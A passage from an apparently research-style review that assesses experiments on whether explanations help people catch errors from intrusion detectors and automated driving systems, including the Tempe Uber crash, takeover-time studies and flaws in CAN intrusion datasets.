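Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help. The confidence bar is the closest to a no-explanation baseline because it gives no reasons, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. The hybrid produced about 16 more correct judgements out of 96 than the bar did, which is encouraging for explanations that people can explore. The counterfactual results also fit the idea that an explanation helps if people can use it to test the verdict, although counterfactuals took the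 most effort.

Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right, so it's impossible to work out how many of its errors people caught. If the AI was right on 85% of the alerts, people would have done better in every style by accepting every recommendation. Rajhans also calls the trust score "trust calibration", which would mean that people trusted the AI when it was right, but describes measuring it with a general scale of trust in automation. Someone who completely trusted a bad recommendation could get a high score.

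The reported statistics also look too strong for so few alerts. With four alerts per style, a person's score could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If all the alerts were equally hard, these coarse scores would vary so much by luck that the test statistic for these differences would be about 3, barely enough for significance, but Rajhans reports 18.42. The participants may have been unusually consistent, but the ranking of the styles needs a larger experiment before anyone uses it to design a vehicle display. Rajhans also calls the sample small and the recommendations preliminary.

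Rastogi and colleagues describe a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts, either with basic explanations or with CORTEX. With CORTEX, the average time per alert fell from 4.1 minutes to 3.3, and reported mental effort fell by 18%. The saving would help a busy centre, but at 3.3 minutes each, 3,832 alerts a day would still take 211 hours. Rastogi and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor the share of alerts the analysts judged correctly.

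In the pilot, people's trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX and 64% with basic explanations. This match is a risky measure of good oversight. If a detector were 95% confident in a false alert, an analyst who recognized the alert as false would score worse than one who trusted it.

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, describe an assistant that suggests which groups of data, such as packet counts or timing, an analyst should look at for a particular alert, rather than recommending a verdict. It is designed to learn these choices from records of earlier investigations. No suitable records were available, so the researchers trained programs to act as analysts and had the assistant imitate them.

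On one set of network recordings, the assistant cut the simulated analysts' false positives by 35–80%. On another, it raised their F1 scores for several difficult attacks from 0.46–0.81 to 0.78–0.91. But a simulated analyst adopted a suggestion only when the extra data made its classifier more confident, a much simpler rule than a person would use. In about 15 cases, this rule replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

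The researchers then tested the assistant on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions. In the first they saw all the data, in the second only the data ContextBuddy selected, and in the third they could switch between the two. Each set of four contained an easy attack, easy normal traffic, a false alert and an attack the classifier had misclassified as harmless.

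| People who answered correctly, out of 13 | All data | Selected data | Free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy attack | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Easy normal traffic | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| False alert | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Missed attack | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| **All judgements (out of 52)** | **34 (65.4%)** | **45 (86.5%)** | **34 (65.4%)** |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |

Seven of the eleven additional correct answers were on the false alerts, which is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a display can help people catch a detector's errors. People who saw the selected data also did better than ContextBuddy alone, which was right on 75% of the alerts. They rated their trust in the AI's explanations slightly lower than when they saw all the data (4.95 against 5.23 out of 7).

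People who saw all the data seem to have had SHAP explanations too, because they rated how much they used them (4.06 out of 5). The comparison is therefore between explaining everything and explaining a well-chosen part, so it isn't evidence that having explanations helps. Nobody who had SHAP values for every feature classified the false alert correctly.

Even that zero should be read with care, because two of the six classes participants could choose, "background" and "benign", meant normal traffic. In the first two conditions, the false alert was background traffic that the classifier had mistaken for password guessing. A participant who answered "benign" would have been marked wrong despite correctly rejecting the attack verdict. In a real centre, either answer would have led the analyst to dismiss the alert.

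The poor result for free switching is also hard to interpret because that condition always came last, when people might have been tired, and used different alerts from the first two. Singh and colleagues think the extra choices may suit experts better. They plan to test professional analysts, whose knowledge of normal traffic could make the assistant either more useful or unnecessary.

A much larger improvement is also claimed in the literature, but the paper cited for it reports no experiment with analysts or anyone else. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, credit Mahbooba and colleagues (2021) with showing that rule-based explanations raised analysts' alert-validation rates from 61% to 94%. Mahbooba and colleagues trained a decision tree on a public dataset from 1999, printed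 five of its rules and compared its accuracy with that of two other models. They argue, plausibly, that readable rules help security staff to trust a detector, but they didn't measure whether they do.

The figure is therefore not evidence of whether explanations help. It would be ambiguous even if somebody had measured it. If "validating" an alert means confirming it, a rise from 61% to 94% is an improvement only if the alerts were correct.

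### Working conditions in vehicle centres

No published controlled experiment seems to have tested explanations with analysts in a vehicle security operations centre. *Vehicle Security Operations Center for Cooperative, Connected and Automated Mobility* (Mayer, Volkersdorfer and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture for such a centre and evaluates it against fourteen criteria, but doesn't test it with analysts. Results from office security centres may not carry over to vehicle centres. *From SOC to VSOC* (2023) compares the two and concludes that vehicle centres mostly can't directly adopt the methods, procedures and technical solutions of office centres.

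The message in the earlier example, which arrives every 8 milliseconds instead of every 10, might come from one car's brake control unit. An office analyst with a similar alert about a server could ask the administrator or check the software's documentation. In a car, the brake unit's supplier probably wrote its software and may be the only company that knows whether the unit ever sends messages faster, perhaps during a self-test. Mayer and colleagues list the complex supply chain and proprietary technology among the features that distinguish vehicle centres. The manufacturer's analyst may decode the message but still have to wait days for the supplier to explain its timing.

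The analyst also has less information while waiting. An office computer is usually online, so the analyst can fetch more logs or call its user. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* describes cars as "nomadic devices" without a permanent connection. The software that filters data in the car can also combine data from several security sensors to reduce false alerts, but it runs before an analyst investigates and may discard messages needed to resolve the alert. Privacy limits the data further, because a car's records can reveal where people went and how they behaved. The organisational context that office analysts wanted most is therefore hardest to get in a vehicle centre.

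A fleet partly makes up for this because an analyst can compare thousands of nearly identical cars, which few offices can do with their machines. If 4,000 cars of the same model began sending the message every 8 milliseconds on the night of a software update, the update is the likely cause. If only one car did, the analyst has a reason to investigate it. Yekta and colleagues suggest linking alerts to relevant security news, which could also show whether somebody has published an attack on that brake unit. An explanation that included the fleet comparison and the news would be closer to what office analysts asked for than a SHAP value for the interval.

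Safety affects which actions an analyst can take in response to an alert. In their office examples, Rastogi and colleagues recommend quarantining a machine or isolating a device. If the alert is false, somebody loses an afternoon's work. Cutting a brake unit off from the network while the car is doing 120 km/h could cause the accident the analyst wants to prevent, but doing nothing could be just as dangerous if the attack is real. An explanation that makes an analyst more willing to act therefore needs to be right more often in a vehicle centre than in an office.

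Analysts will usually be too late to protect the first car affected. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that their interface doesn't meet real-time requirements, but accept this because people have to verify the decisions and actions anyway. The centre's main contribution is therefore to protect the rest of the fleet and preserve evidence. Singh and Mulgund found that analysts in offices feel pressure to make the decision that is easiest to defend. That pressure could be stronger in vehicle security, because Mayer and colleagues expect incidents there to lead to legal action.

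Repairs are slow as well. An office can often patch or replace a compromised computer within a day. With the brake unit, the supplier may have to develop a fix and the manufacturer test it, sometimes followed by a new approval, and then each owner has to install it or bring the car in. VicOne's *Simplifying Security Collaboration*, a brochure from a seller of vehicle security services, says the monitoring team must navigate a "complex network of affected parties" to deploy a patch.

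The same delay applies to repairing the detector if it runs in the car. If the 8-millisecond alert is false, analysts may keep seeing it, with the same accurate explanation each time, until the next software update. They will probably learn to dismiss it on sight, so they could miss an attacker who speeds up the same message during those months.

Planting staged attacks among the familiar false alerts, as airports do with weapon images, would show how often this happens. But realistic material is scarce. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* found so little data on attacks across a fleet that it used a purpose-written simulator to generate logs. A simulator supplies the correct answers that an experiment needs. But analysts have to tell attacks apart from harmless oddities, and a simulator can include only the oddities its programmers thought of.

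## Evidence from drivers and remote operators

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The driver had a few seconds at most to respond, far less than the five minutes a security analyst may have for an alert.

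The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered what the software had registered and worked out where the driver had been looking. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail for readers to consider what an explanation could have changed.

### What the car registered in Tempe

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

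| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
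| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object even though she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

Uber's software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and it relied on the safety driver to step in. But the software did not alert the driver when the delay began. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. Until then, this was a silent failure, meaning a failure of driving automation without warning to the human.

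The driver had a tablet that showed the route and the car's movement. A phone lower in the console was streaming a television show, according to the provider's records. The driver looked towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

No explanation on the tablet could have helped a driver who was looking at a phone. An attentive driver would have seen Herzberg clearly under the streetlights and, the NTSB estimated, had two to four seconds to respond. This estimate seems cautious because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, even though a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at a steady speed. Allowing for this adds about a second to the estimate.

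Explaining the car's plan could even have made things worse. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, a faithful display would have shown an object outside the car's path. A driver who had noticed something at the roadside might have found this reassuring.

The changing classifications were themselves a warning sign. An anomaly detector that counted them could have raised an alert at the third change, about 3.8 seconds before the impact. Whether such a detector would have been usable depends on how often harmless objects also changed classification. Uber could have measured this, because its test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

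The Volvo's own collision warning, which gives no reasons, would probably have helped more than an explanation. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched off both functions during automated driving, partly because its radar and the Volvo's could interfere with each other.

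Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

Uber also went back to putting two people in each test car. It had removed the second person in autumn 2017, less than six months before the crash. Before then, one person had watched the road while the second used a laptop to monitor the car's path and note unexpected behaviour. The second person could have read an explanation while the first kept watching the road.

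### The time needed to take over

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how people take control back from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, usually steering or braking. One earlier review of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

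Some drivers take much longer than average to respond, so a warning timed for the average driver will come too late for many. Response time also depends on what the driver is doing. In one study, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds, and older ones took 4.33 seconds.

These averages show how little time an explanation would have had in Tempe. Suppose an alert about the changing classifications had sounded 3.8 seconds before the impact, and the driver had braked $t$ seconds later. If the car travelled at a steady speed $v$ until then and braked at a constant rate $a$, its speed on reaching Herzberg would have been

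$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2av(3.8 - t)},$$

or zero if the quantity under the root is negative. With $v$ at 44 mph and $a$ at 0.92 g, the braking that police found possible on that road, the results are:

| Time from alert to braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.14 seconds (average in manufacturers' cases) | Stops about 30 metres short |
| 2.72 seconds (average across studies) | Hits her at 4 mph |
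| 3 seconds (the same driver, earlier in the trip) | Hits her at 23 mph |
| 3.72 seconds (average across studies, plus one second of reading) | Hits her at 42 mph |

The third row uses a response from the same journey. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the driver that it was switching itself off, and the driver took control three seconds later.

Adults read only about four words in one second, so the display suggested earlier for the forged position message, "Braking for reported car; camera and radar see a clear lane", would take nearly three seconds to read. The driver in that example had only 2.3 seconds after the alert. A driver could read "Lane clear" in time, but would need to have learned beforehand what it meant and how to respond.

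Changing how an alert is delivered can shorten takeover time, even if the alert explains nothing. In another study that Liang and colleagues cite, people watching a video took over in 2.42 seconds after a visual request and in 1.88 seconds when the request also included a vibration. All these times are measured from a request, but in a silent failure the driver first has to notice that something is wrong.

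### Displays in silent failures

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether displays help drivers notice silent failures. They put 48 drivers in a simulator of a car that steers and brakes by itself but needs constant supervision. Each driver faced six silent failures. In three, the hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, was in plain view. In the other three, it was hidden at first, for example behind a parked car.

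Each driver had one of four displays, projected onto the view of the road:

- Boxes around the objects that the car had detected.
- A green line for the path that the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds.
- Both the boxes and the line.
- Neither.

During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both. A driver could therefore discover the car's error by comparing the display with the road, which makes the experiment a much better test of error-catching than a survey about trust. The display also runs all the time, so drivers can check it even when the detector misses a hazard and there is no alert to explain.

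Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures. The displays had no significant effect on this ($p \approx 0.2$), but the statistical model also included the drivers' situation awareness, their grasp of what was around them and what was about to happen. If the displays helped drivers by making them more aware, the model would count most of that improvement as an effect of awareness, so the result doesn't test whether the displays helped overall.

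Wang and colleagues next used a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a display into a part that passes through awareness and a part that doesn't:

$$\text{total effect} = a \times b + c'.$$

$a$ is the display's effect on awareness, $b$ is the relation between awareness and taking over, and $c'$ is the display's remaining effect. The table gives their estimates for takeover success compared with no display. The last column is the sum of the two parts.

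| Display | Through awareness ($a \times b$) | Remaining effect ($c'$) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

All three effects through awareness were statistically significant, and the boxes had the largest. If the total of 0.44 is right, a driver who catches 80% of failures without the boxes would catch roughly 90% with them. But the remaining effect is uncertain enough that the true total could be zero.

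A significant effect through awareness doesn't establish that a display helps overall. Drivers who saw the planned path rated their awareness higher, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often, but the display's remaining effect cancelled this gain, leaving no estimated benefit. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path did improve responses to silent failures, so whether showing it helps remains an open question.

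The analysis also can't establish that awareness caused the takeovers. The researchers assigned the displays at random but could not assign awareness, which drivers rated only after each event. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian will naturally feel more aware than a driver who has just hit one. If success raised the ratings, and a display raised them just by showing more information, the analysis could find an effect through awareness even for a display that helped nobody. The remaining effect would then be negative and cancel it, which is the pattern for the planned path.

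The experiment was also small, with only 12 drivers per display. The researchers calculated that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the displays don't work. The published summary of takeovers covers 218 events, although 48 drivers with six failures each make 288.

The combined display raised drivers' trust the most, by about 21 points (ratings ran from 0 to 91), and the planned path alone raised it by about 16. The boxes alone had no significant effect on trust, but they made drivers more aware than the combined display did, which may have put too much on the windscreen at once. All these drivers were rating a car that had repeatedly failed to deal with hazards.

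Darkness and hidden hazards had clearer effects than any display. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night, and about one second later when the hazard was hidden at first.

The measure of success was also generous. A takeover counted if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10% before the collision. The simulator then paused and skipped ahead as if the driver had avoided the hazard. By this rule, even the Tempe driver, who turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, might have counted as a success. Drivers took control an average of 1.1 seconds before the collision, about the minimum needed to stop from 44 mph on the road in Tempe.

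Displays in real cars would be harder to use than the simulated ones. In the simulator, the experimenters scripted the boxes, so a missing box was a reliable sign of danger. In Tempe, the software changed its classification of one person many times in five seconds. If boxes in a real car often flickered or disappeared around harmless objects, drivers would learn to ignore a missing one. The simulator recorded takeovers when nothing was wrong, but the main analyses leave them out, so it's unclear whether any display led to more needless interventions.

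The drivers also knew what to expect, because they had practised with a silent failure before the experiment. The Tempe driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so drivers may not watch a display that helps in a simulator when their car almost never fails.

Drivers can also feel through the steering wheel what the car is about to do, without reading anything. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people overtake traffic in a simulator while the automation steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel. In the other, the automation gave way when the driver pushed hard enough and took control back about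 a second after the driver stopped. When the driver and the automation pushed against each other harder, drivers felt less understood by the car. They liked gentle guidance that matched their intentions but disliked a wheel that resisted them. The study didn't compare these modes with an explanation display, so it can't show which would help drivers catch more errors. It does suggest that signalling through the wheel can make the automation harder to overrule.

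### Passengers who hear wrong explanations

People notice when a car describes the road wrongly. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three automated rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. A voice announced what the car had detected and why it was acting, as in "stopping because cyclist is crossing my lane". On one ride, one of the 22 announcements was wrong, for example calling a car a van. On another, 12 of the 24 were wrong. On the remaining ride, the announcements were too vague to reveal such mistakes, calling pedestrians "road users" and both bicycles and cars "vehicles".

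The passengers could press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | 1 of 22 wrong | 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

The eleven extra mistakes came with 3.26 extra presses. Even if every extra press marked a mistake, passengers flagged only about 30% of the extra mistakes. They may have noticed more than they flagged, since 25 comments called the explanations on the worst ride implausible, but many of the mistakes were too trivial to worry about. The analysis doesn't match presses to particular announcements, so it can't distinguish mistakes that passengers missed from those they noticed but didn't flag.

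The car drove correctly on every ride, and the researchers added the mistakes to the announcements afterwards, so a press doesn't show that someone caught a driving error either. Passengers couldn't take over, and their wish to do so showed no statistically significant difference between the two rides with specific announcements. The experiment therefore measured unease about the car's perception. Grabbing the wheel because of this unease, had that been possible, would have been unnecessary and possibly dangerous.

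The same announcements would be useful evidence for an engineer. Mistaking a car for a van is usually harmless, but mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle contributed to the crash in Tempe, because the software predicted that a bicycle would travel along the lane. A passenger can't tell which mistakes affect the driving.

Vague announcements can hide such problems completely. One passenger felt less anxious because the general terms made the car seem to understand its surroundings better. Under the same rules, a display in Tempe would have labeled both a vehicle and a bicycle "vehicle", hiding part of the confusion. Vague terms may suit a passenger who can't do anything about the car's mistakes, but not a safety driver who is there to catch them.

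Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, found that wrong explanations also lower people's opinion of the driving itself. They showed 232 people short videos of simulated driving. Each scene had three versions with the same correct driving but different explanations. When the car was braking for a pedestrian, for example, one explanation was accurate, one gave the wrong reason (braking for a cyclist), and one gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason (merging right because of a cyclist).

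| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence fell by about another 0.45 points when the action the car claimed to be taking would have caused an accident, so viewers seem to have considered what the mistake could lead to. But they watched videos and answered questions, so the fall in reliance is a stated preference. Most people also said they would rather take control even when the explanation was right. Each person saw all three versions of the same scene, which probably made the mistakes more obvious than they would be on a single ride.

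The viewers would be justified in rating the driving lower if the explanation accurately reported what the driving software had registered. In that case, "a cyclist is crossing" would be evidence that the software had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. But if a separate language model had guessed the reason from the video, as Video-LLaVA did when it described a red light as green, the mistake would not be evidence about the driving. A passenger who hears only the explanation can't tell whether it came from the driving software or a separate model.

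Kaufman and colleagues also describe an earlier simulator study by Koo and colleagues. People in that study drove more safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, although they preferred to hear only why.

### People who supervise from outside the car

Omeiza and colleagues suggest that revealing perception errors could help remote operators recognise when to take control, but they tested only passengers. A remote operator has some advantages over a passenger, such as training and a purpose-built screen, but can't feel the car move, may be responsible for several cars, and sees everything after a delay. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and a command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 44 mph travels about six metres in that time, not counting the time the operator spends thinking.

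Robotaxi companies can avoid some of this problem by having people advise the car instead of driving it. In 2024 Waymo described a system in which a car in an unclear situation sends a question to a remote worker, who can look at the camera images and answer. The car stays in control and doesn't have to follow the advice.

The arrangement depends on the car detecting when it needs help. In Tempe, the software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and for most of the time before that it had a definite but wrong classification of the pedestrian. Little in its output would have triggered a question to a remote operator, and an answer would probably have come too late.

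Requests can also arrive faster than people can answer them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars requested confirmation at unlit traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that the surge of requests created a backlog and some cars added to congestion while they waited. An anomaly detector could cause a similar surge if a software update triggered the same false alert across a fleet, and explaining each alert separately wouldn't clear the queue.

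Remote operators could benefit more than drivers from an explanation that warns them the video may be forged, because they depend on it. If an alert identified the front camera's data as suspect, the operator would know to stop the car or rely on radar and lidar instead. However, X-SPUR explained injected video less well than any other attack.

### From displays to alerts

Wang and colleagues displayed the car's perception and plans, Omeiza and Kaufman and their colleagues explained perception and driving decisions, and George and colleagues used no explanation display. None of these experiments tested alerts from an anomaly detector. Their results apply best to alerts about something a person can see. If a detector flags a car that the perception system reports in an empty lane, a driver can compare the alert with the road, much as Wang's drivers could look for a missing box.

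These findings carry over poorly to attacks inside the car, such as forged speed messages on the CAN bus. A driver can't verify a warning like "speed message abnormal" by looking at the road, and has no obvious way to respond to it. An instruction such as "slow down and pull over" would be more useful, but the driver would have to trust the detector to follow it.

An experiment on such alerts would also have to count needless interventions, because most alerts are likely to be false. Braking hard for a false alert can cause a collision from behind. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking, but a display that made drivers quicker to brake could cause more rear-end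 collisions even while it helped drivers catch real failures.

The experiment would need many more drivers than Wang and colleagues had. If an explanation raised the share of failures that drivers catch from 80% to 90%, researchers would need about 200 failures with the explanation and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. Drivers become more alert after the first failure, so a realistic test could use only one failure per driver. Comparing a single explanation with an unexplained alert would therefore take about 400 drivers, most of whom would have to spend long enough in an uneventful simulated drive to stop expecting anything to go wrong.

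## Evidence from engineers and investigators

Engineers and accident investigators can spend weeks on one detector, rerun it and collect new data. Shortcuts are the defect that researchers most often hope explanations will reveal.

### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the recorded data but may be missing on the road. The detector that mistook a hot engine for an attack was an invented example, but real recordings contain similar features. An online walkthrough by TU Wien deletes the timestamps from a network dataset because a model would otherwise learn the time of day when the attack was recorded. Koltai and colleagues describe a less obvious example in what seems to be the most widely used CAN dataset, from a Hyundai YF Sonata. Its makers ran the attacks while the car was parked but recorded the normal traffic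 while driving, so a detector could get part of its score by recognising a parked car. Testing on held-out recordings from the same dataset wouldn't reveal this, because they differ in the same way.

In *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022), Arthur Jacobs and colleagues used their tool, Trustee, to expose several shortcuts in office-network security models. Trustee fits a decision tree to the opaque model's outputs, repeatedly refits it using examples where the tree and model disagree, then prunes the tree until a person can read it. Tian and Wang later applied Trustee to CAN detectors.

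One of the models was built to detect Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory by sending requests that state a false length. The tree pointed to unusually long and large exchanges. The researchers checked the recordings and found that the staged attack had kept its connection open between malicious requests, which a real attacker doesn't need to do. They then staged Heartbleed with connections that closed after each request, and the model failed to recognise it. The tree made them suspicious, but they needed knowledge of networks to see what was odd about the recorded attack and a new attack to confirm the problem.

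The Heartbleed recordings come from CIC-IDS2017, a popular dataset that has other faults too. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly assembled connections, incoherent timestamps and labelling problems, and describes two repaired versions.

### Two important bytes

*CANGuard* (Sajib, Mia and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network of the same name that sorts short sequences of CAN messages into normal traffic, message floods and four kinds of forgery, which target the accelerator, engine speed, road speed and steering wheel. Its accuracy is 99.89% on a public dataset. According to a SHAP analysis, DATA_4 and DATA_5, the fifth and sixth of a message's eight data bytes, contribute most to the network's output. Sajib and colleagues say that this fits the forgeries, in which an attacker changes specific bytes to alter a signal.

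That comment would fit almost any pair of bytes, since every forged message must differ from a genuine one somewhere. Le and Alsmadi (2025), in *Intrusion Detection in Internet of Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, ran a statistical test on the same dataset and found that the message identifier and the *first* three bytes best revealed forgeries. CANGuard's SHAP ranking puts those three bytes low. The results don't contradict each other, because the test examines each input separately, while SHAP examines what one network used. But either ranking could have prompted the same comment about the attack.

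CANGuard also leaves out the message identifier. This makes some sense, because all the floods in the dataset use identifier 291 and the forgeries use only four others, so a detector could memorise those five numbers. But without the identifier, DATA_4 has no fixed meaning. It might hold part of the steering angle in one message and a counter in the next, and SHAP's average over all messages doesn't show which of the two mattered.

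An auditor therefore has to find out how the attack messages were made. The University of New Brunswick, which published the dataset as CICIoV2024, ran five attacks on a 2019 Ford that could not move. Each published row contains a message's identifier, its eight bytes and its labels, but no timestamp. Le and Alsmadi counted 1,408,219 rows, of which only 3,568 are distinct. Among the 109,819 forged messages, there are only 20 distinct ones.

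Le and Alsmadi list 21 distinct messages among the 74,663 flood messages, but the real number is probably one. With 21, the categories add up to 20 more than the total. The test data also contain no flood messages, although a proportional sample of 21 should have included about six.

This repetition explains why much simpler detectors can get perfect scores. Palma, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Class Intrusion Detection in Internet of Vehicles*, reached 100% accuracy on CICIoV2024 with ordinary tree-based models. They describe preparing the data only by encoding the labels and rescaling the inputs. Each distinct message appears almost 400 times on average, so a random test set would consist almost entirely of exact copies of training messages, and a lookup table could do as well as a learned model.

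Sajib and colleagues removed the duplicates, which prevents this but creates other problems. About 21 attack messages remain, and the flood probably shrinks to a single row. A detector trained on that row can learn its contents but not what distinguishes a flood from other traffic. CANGuard is also supposed to learn from sequences, but rows that are now adjacent may have been far apart in the original traffic.

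The high accuracy means little on such data. If CANGuard's test set has the same mix as the distinct messages, a program that labels every message "normal" would be right 99.4% of the time. One of Le and Alsmadi's models, a logistic regression, seems to have done this and scored 99.44%. Their final model caught four of the six attack messages in its test set, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 22% to 96%.

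Under the formula for staged attacks, if a detector caught all 184,482 attack messages and each were a separate trial, an auditor could be fairly confident that its miss rate was below 0.002%. Counting copies of the same message only once leaves 21 trials and raises that limit to 13%. Even 13% is too low, because the 21 messages come from only five attacks.

The University of New Brunswick points out that control units really do send the repeated packets. This is a fair defence of the recording, but an attacker can choose values that nobody recorded. SHAP could rank the same two bytes first whether CANGuard had learned a real sign of attack or an artefact, so an auditor would need new data to tell which it was.

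| What the detector may rely on | What would happen in a test |
|---|---|
| A forged signal that conflicts with the rest of the car | It catches new forged values and ignores ordinary driving |
| The exact values that the researchers sent | It misses new forged values |
| Unused bytes that the attack tool filled in differently | It misses forgeries that copy the genuine filling |
| Signal values that are rare in a standing car | It raises false alerts when the car moves |

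An attribution can therefore point to the right byte even if the detector uses it for a bad reason. The manufacturer's CAN database would narrow the possible explanations by showing what the byte means under each identifier, but the tests in the table would still be needed to determine which one is true.

### Two cars and the same attacks

Koltai and colleagues learned a lot about five CAN detectors without computing any explanations. One of their datasets contains identical attacks on traffic from an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. A detector that learns which vehicle states normally occur together had an F1 score of 89% on the Renault and 30% on the Opel. Its balanced accuracy on the Opel was 50%, the same as guessing. Since the attacks were the same, they attribute the difference to the cars' normal traffic.

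The method itself worked on one car and failed on the other. These failures don't come from moving a trained detector to an unfamiliar car. Cars use different identifiers and signals, so each detector presumably had to learn its own car's normal traffic first.

Sorting the results by attack is just as informative. These are the best F1 scores, in percent, for three of the detectors across the datasets:

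| Attack | Vehicle states | Message order | Boundary around normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message flood | 86.1 | 40.7 | 94.2 |
| Random messages | 79.0 | 14.6 | 43.1 |
| Injection under a chosen identifier | 65.2 | 29.0 | 90.4 |
| Altered signal | 69.7 | 36.5 | 33.8 |
| Replayed messages | 50.7 | 26.3 | 2.7 |
| Silenced control unit | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

An engineer can see from this table that none of the three detectors is much use against a silenced control unit. SHAP explanations of the alerts could hardly have shown this, because the detectors mostly raised no alerts.

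The other two detectors are deep neural networks that reconstruct signals. On SynCAN, a synthetic dataset with a few similar signals, both had F1 scores above 86%. On the ROAD dataset, recorded from a real car, one score fell to 66% and the other to 16%. Koltai and colleagues tried other settings, but the pattern remained. They suspect that one network's design suits signals that behave alike but works poorly on the varied signals in a real car.

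The test scores show that a detector fails on the Opel or on ROAD, but they don't explain why, which an engineer needs to know to repair it. Comparing explanations for the Opel and the Renault might suggest a cause, which the engineer could then test by changing the detector.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can test whether explanations help people discover shortcuts by building a model with a known flaw and asking people to judge it. The experiments so far have mostly used images rather than vehicle network data.

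An early test of LIME's explanations went well. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its training pictures, all the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow, so the classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

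| Students, out of 27 | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
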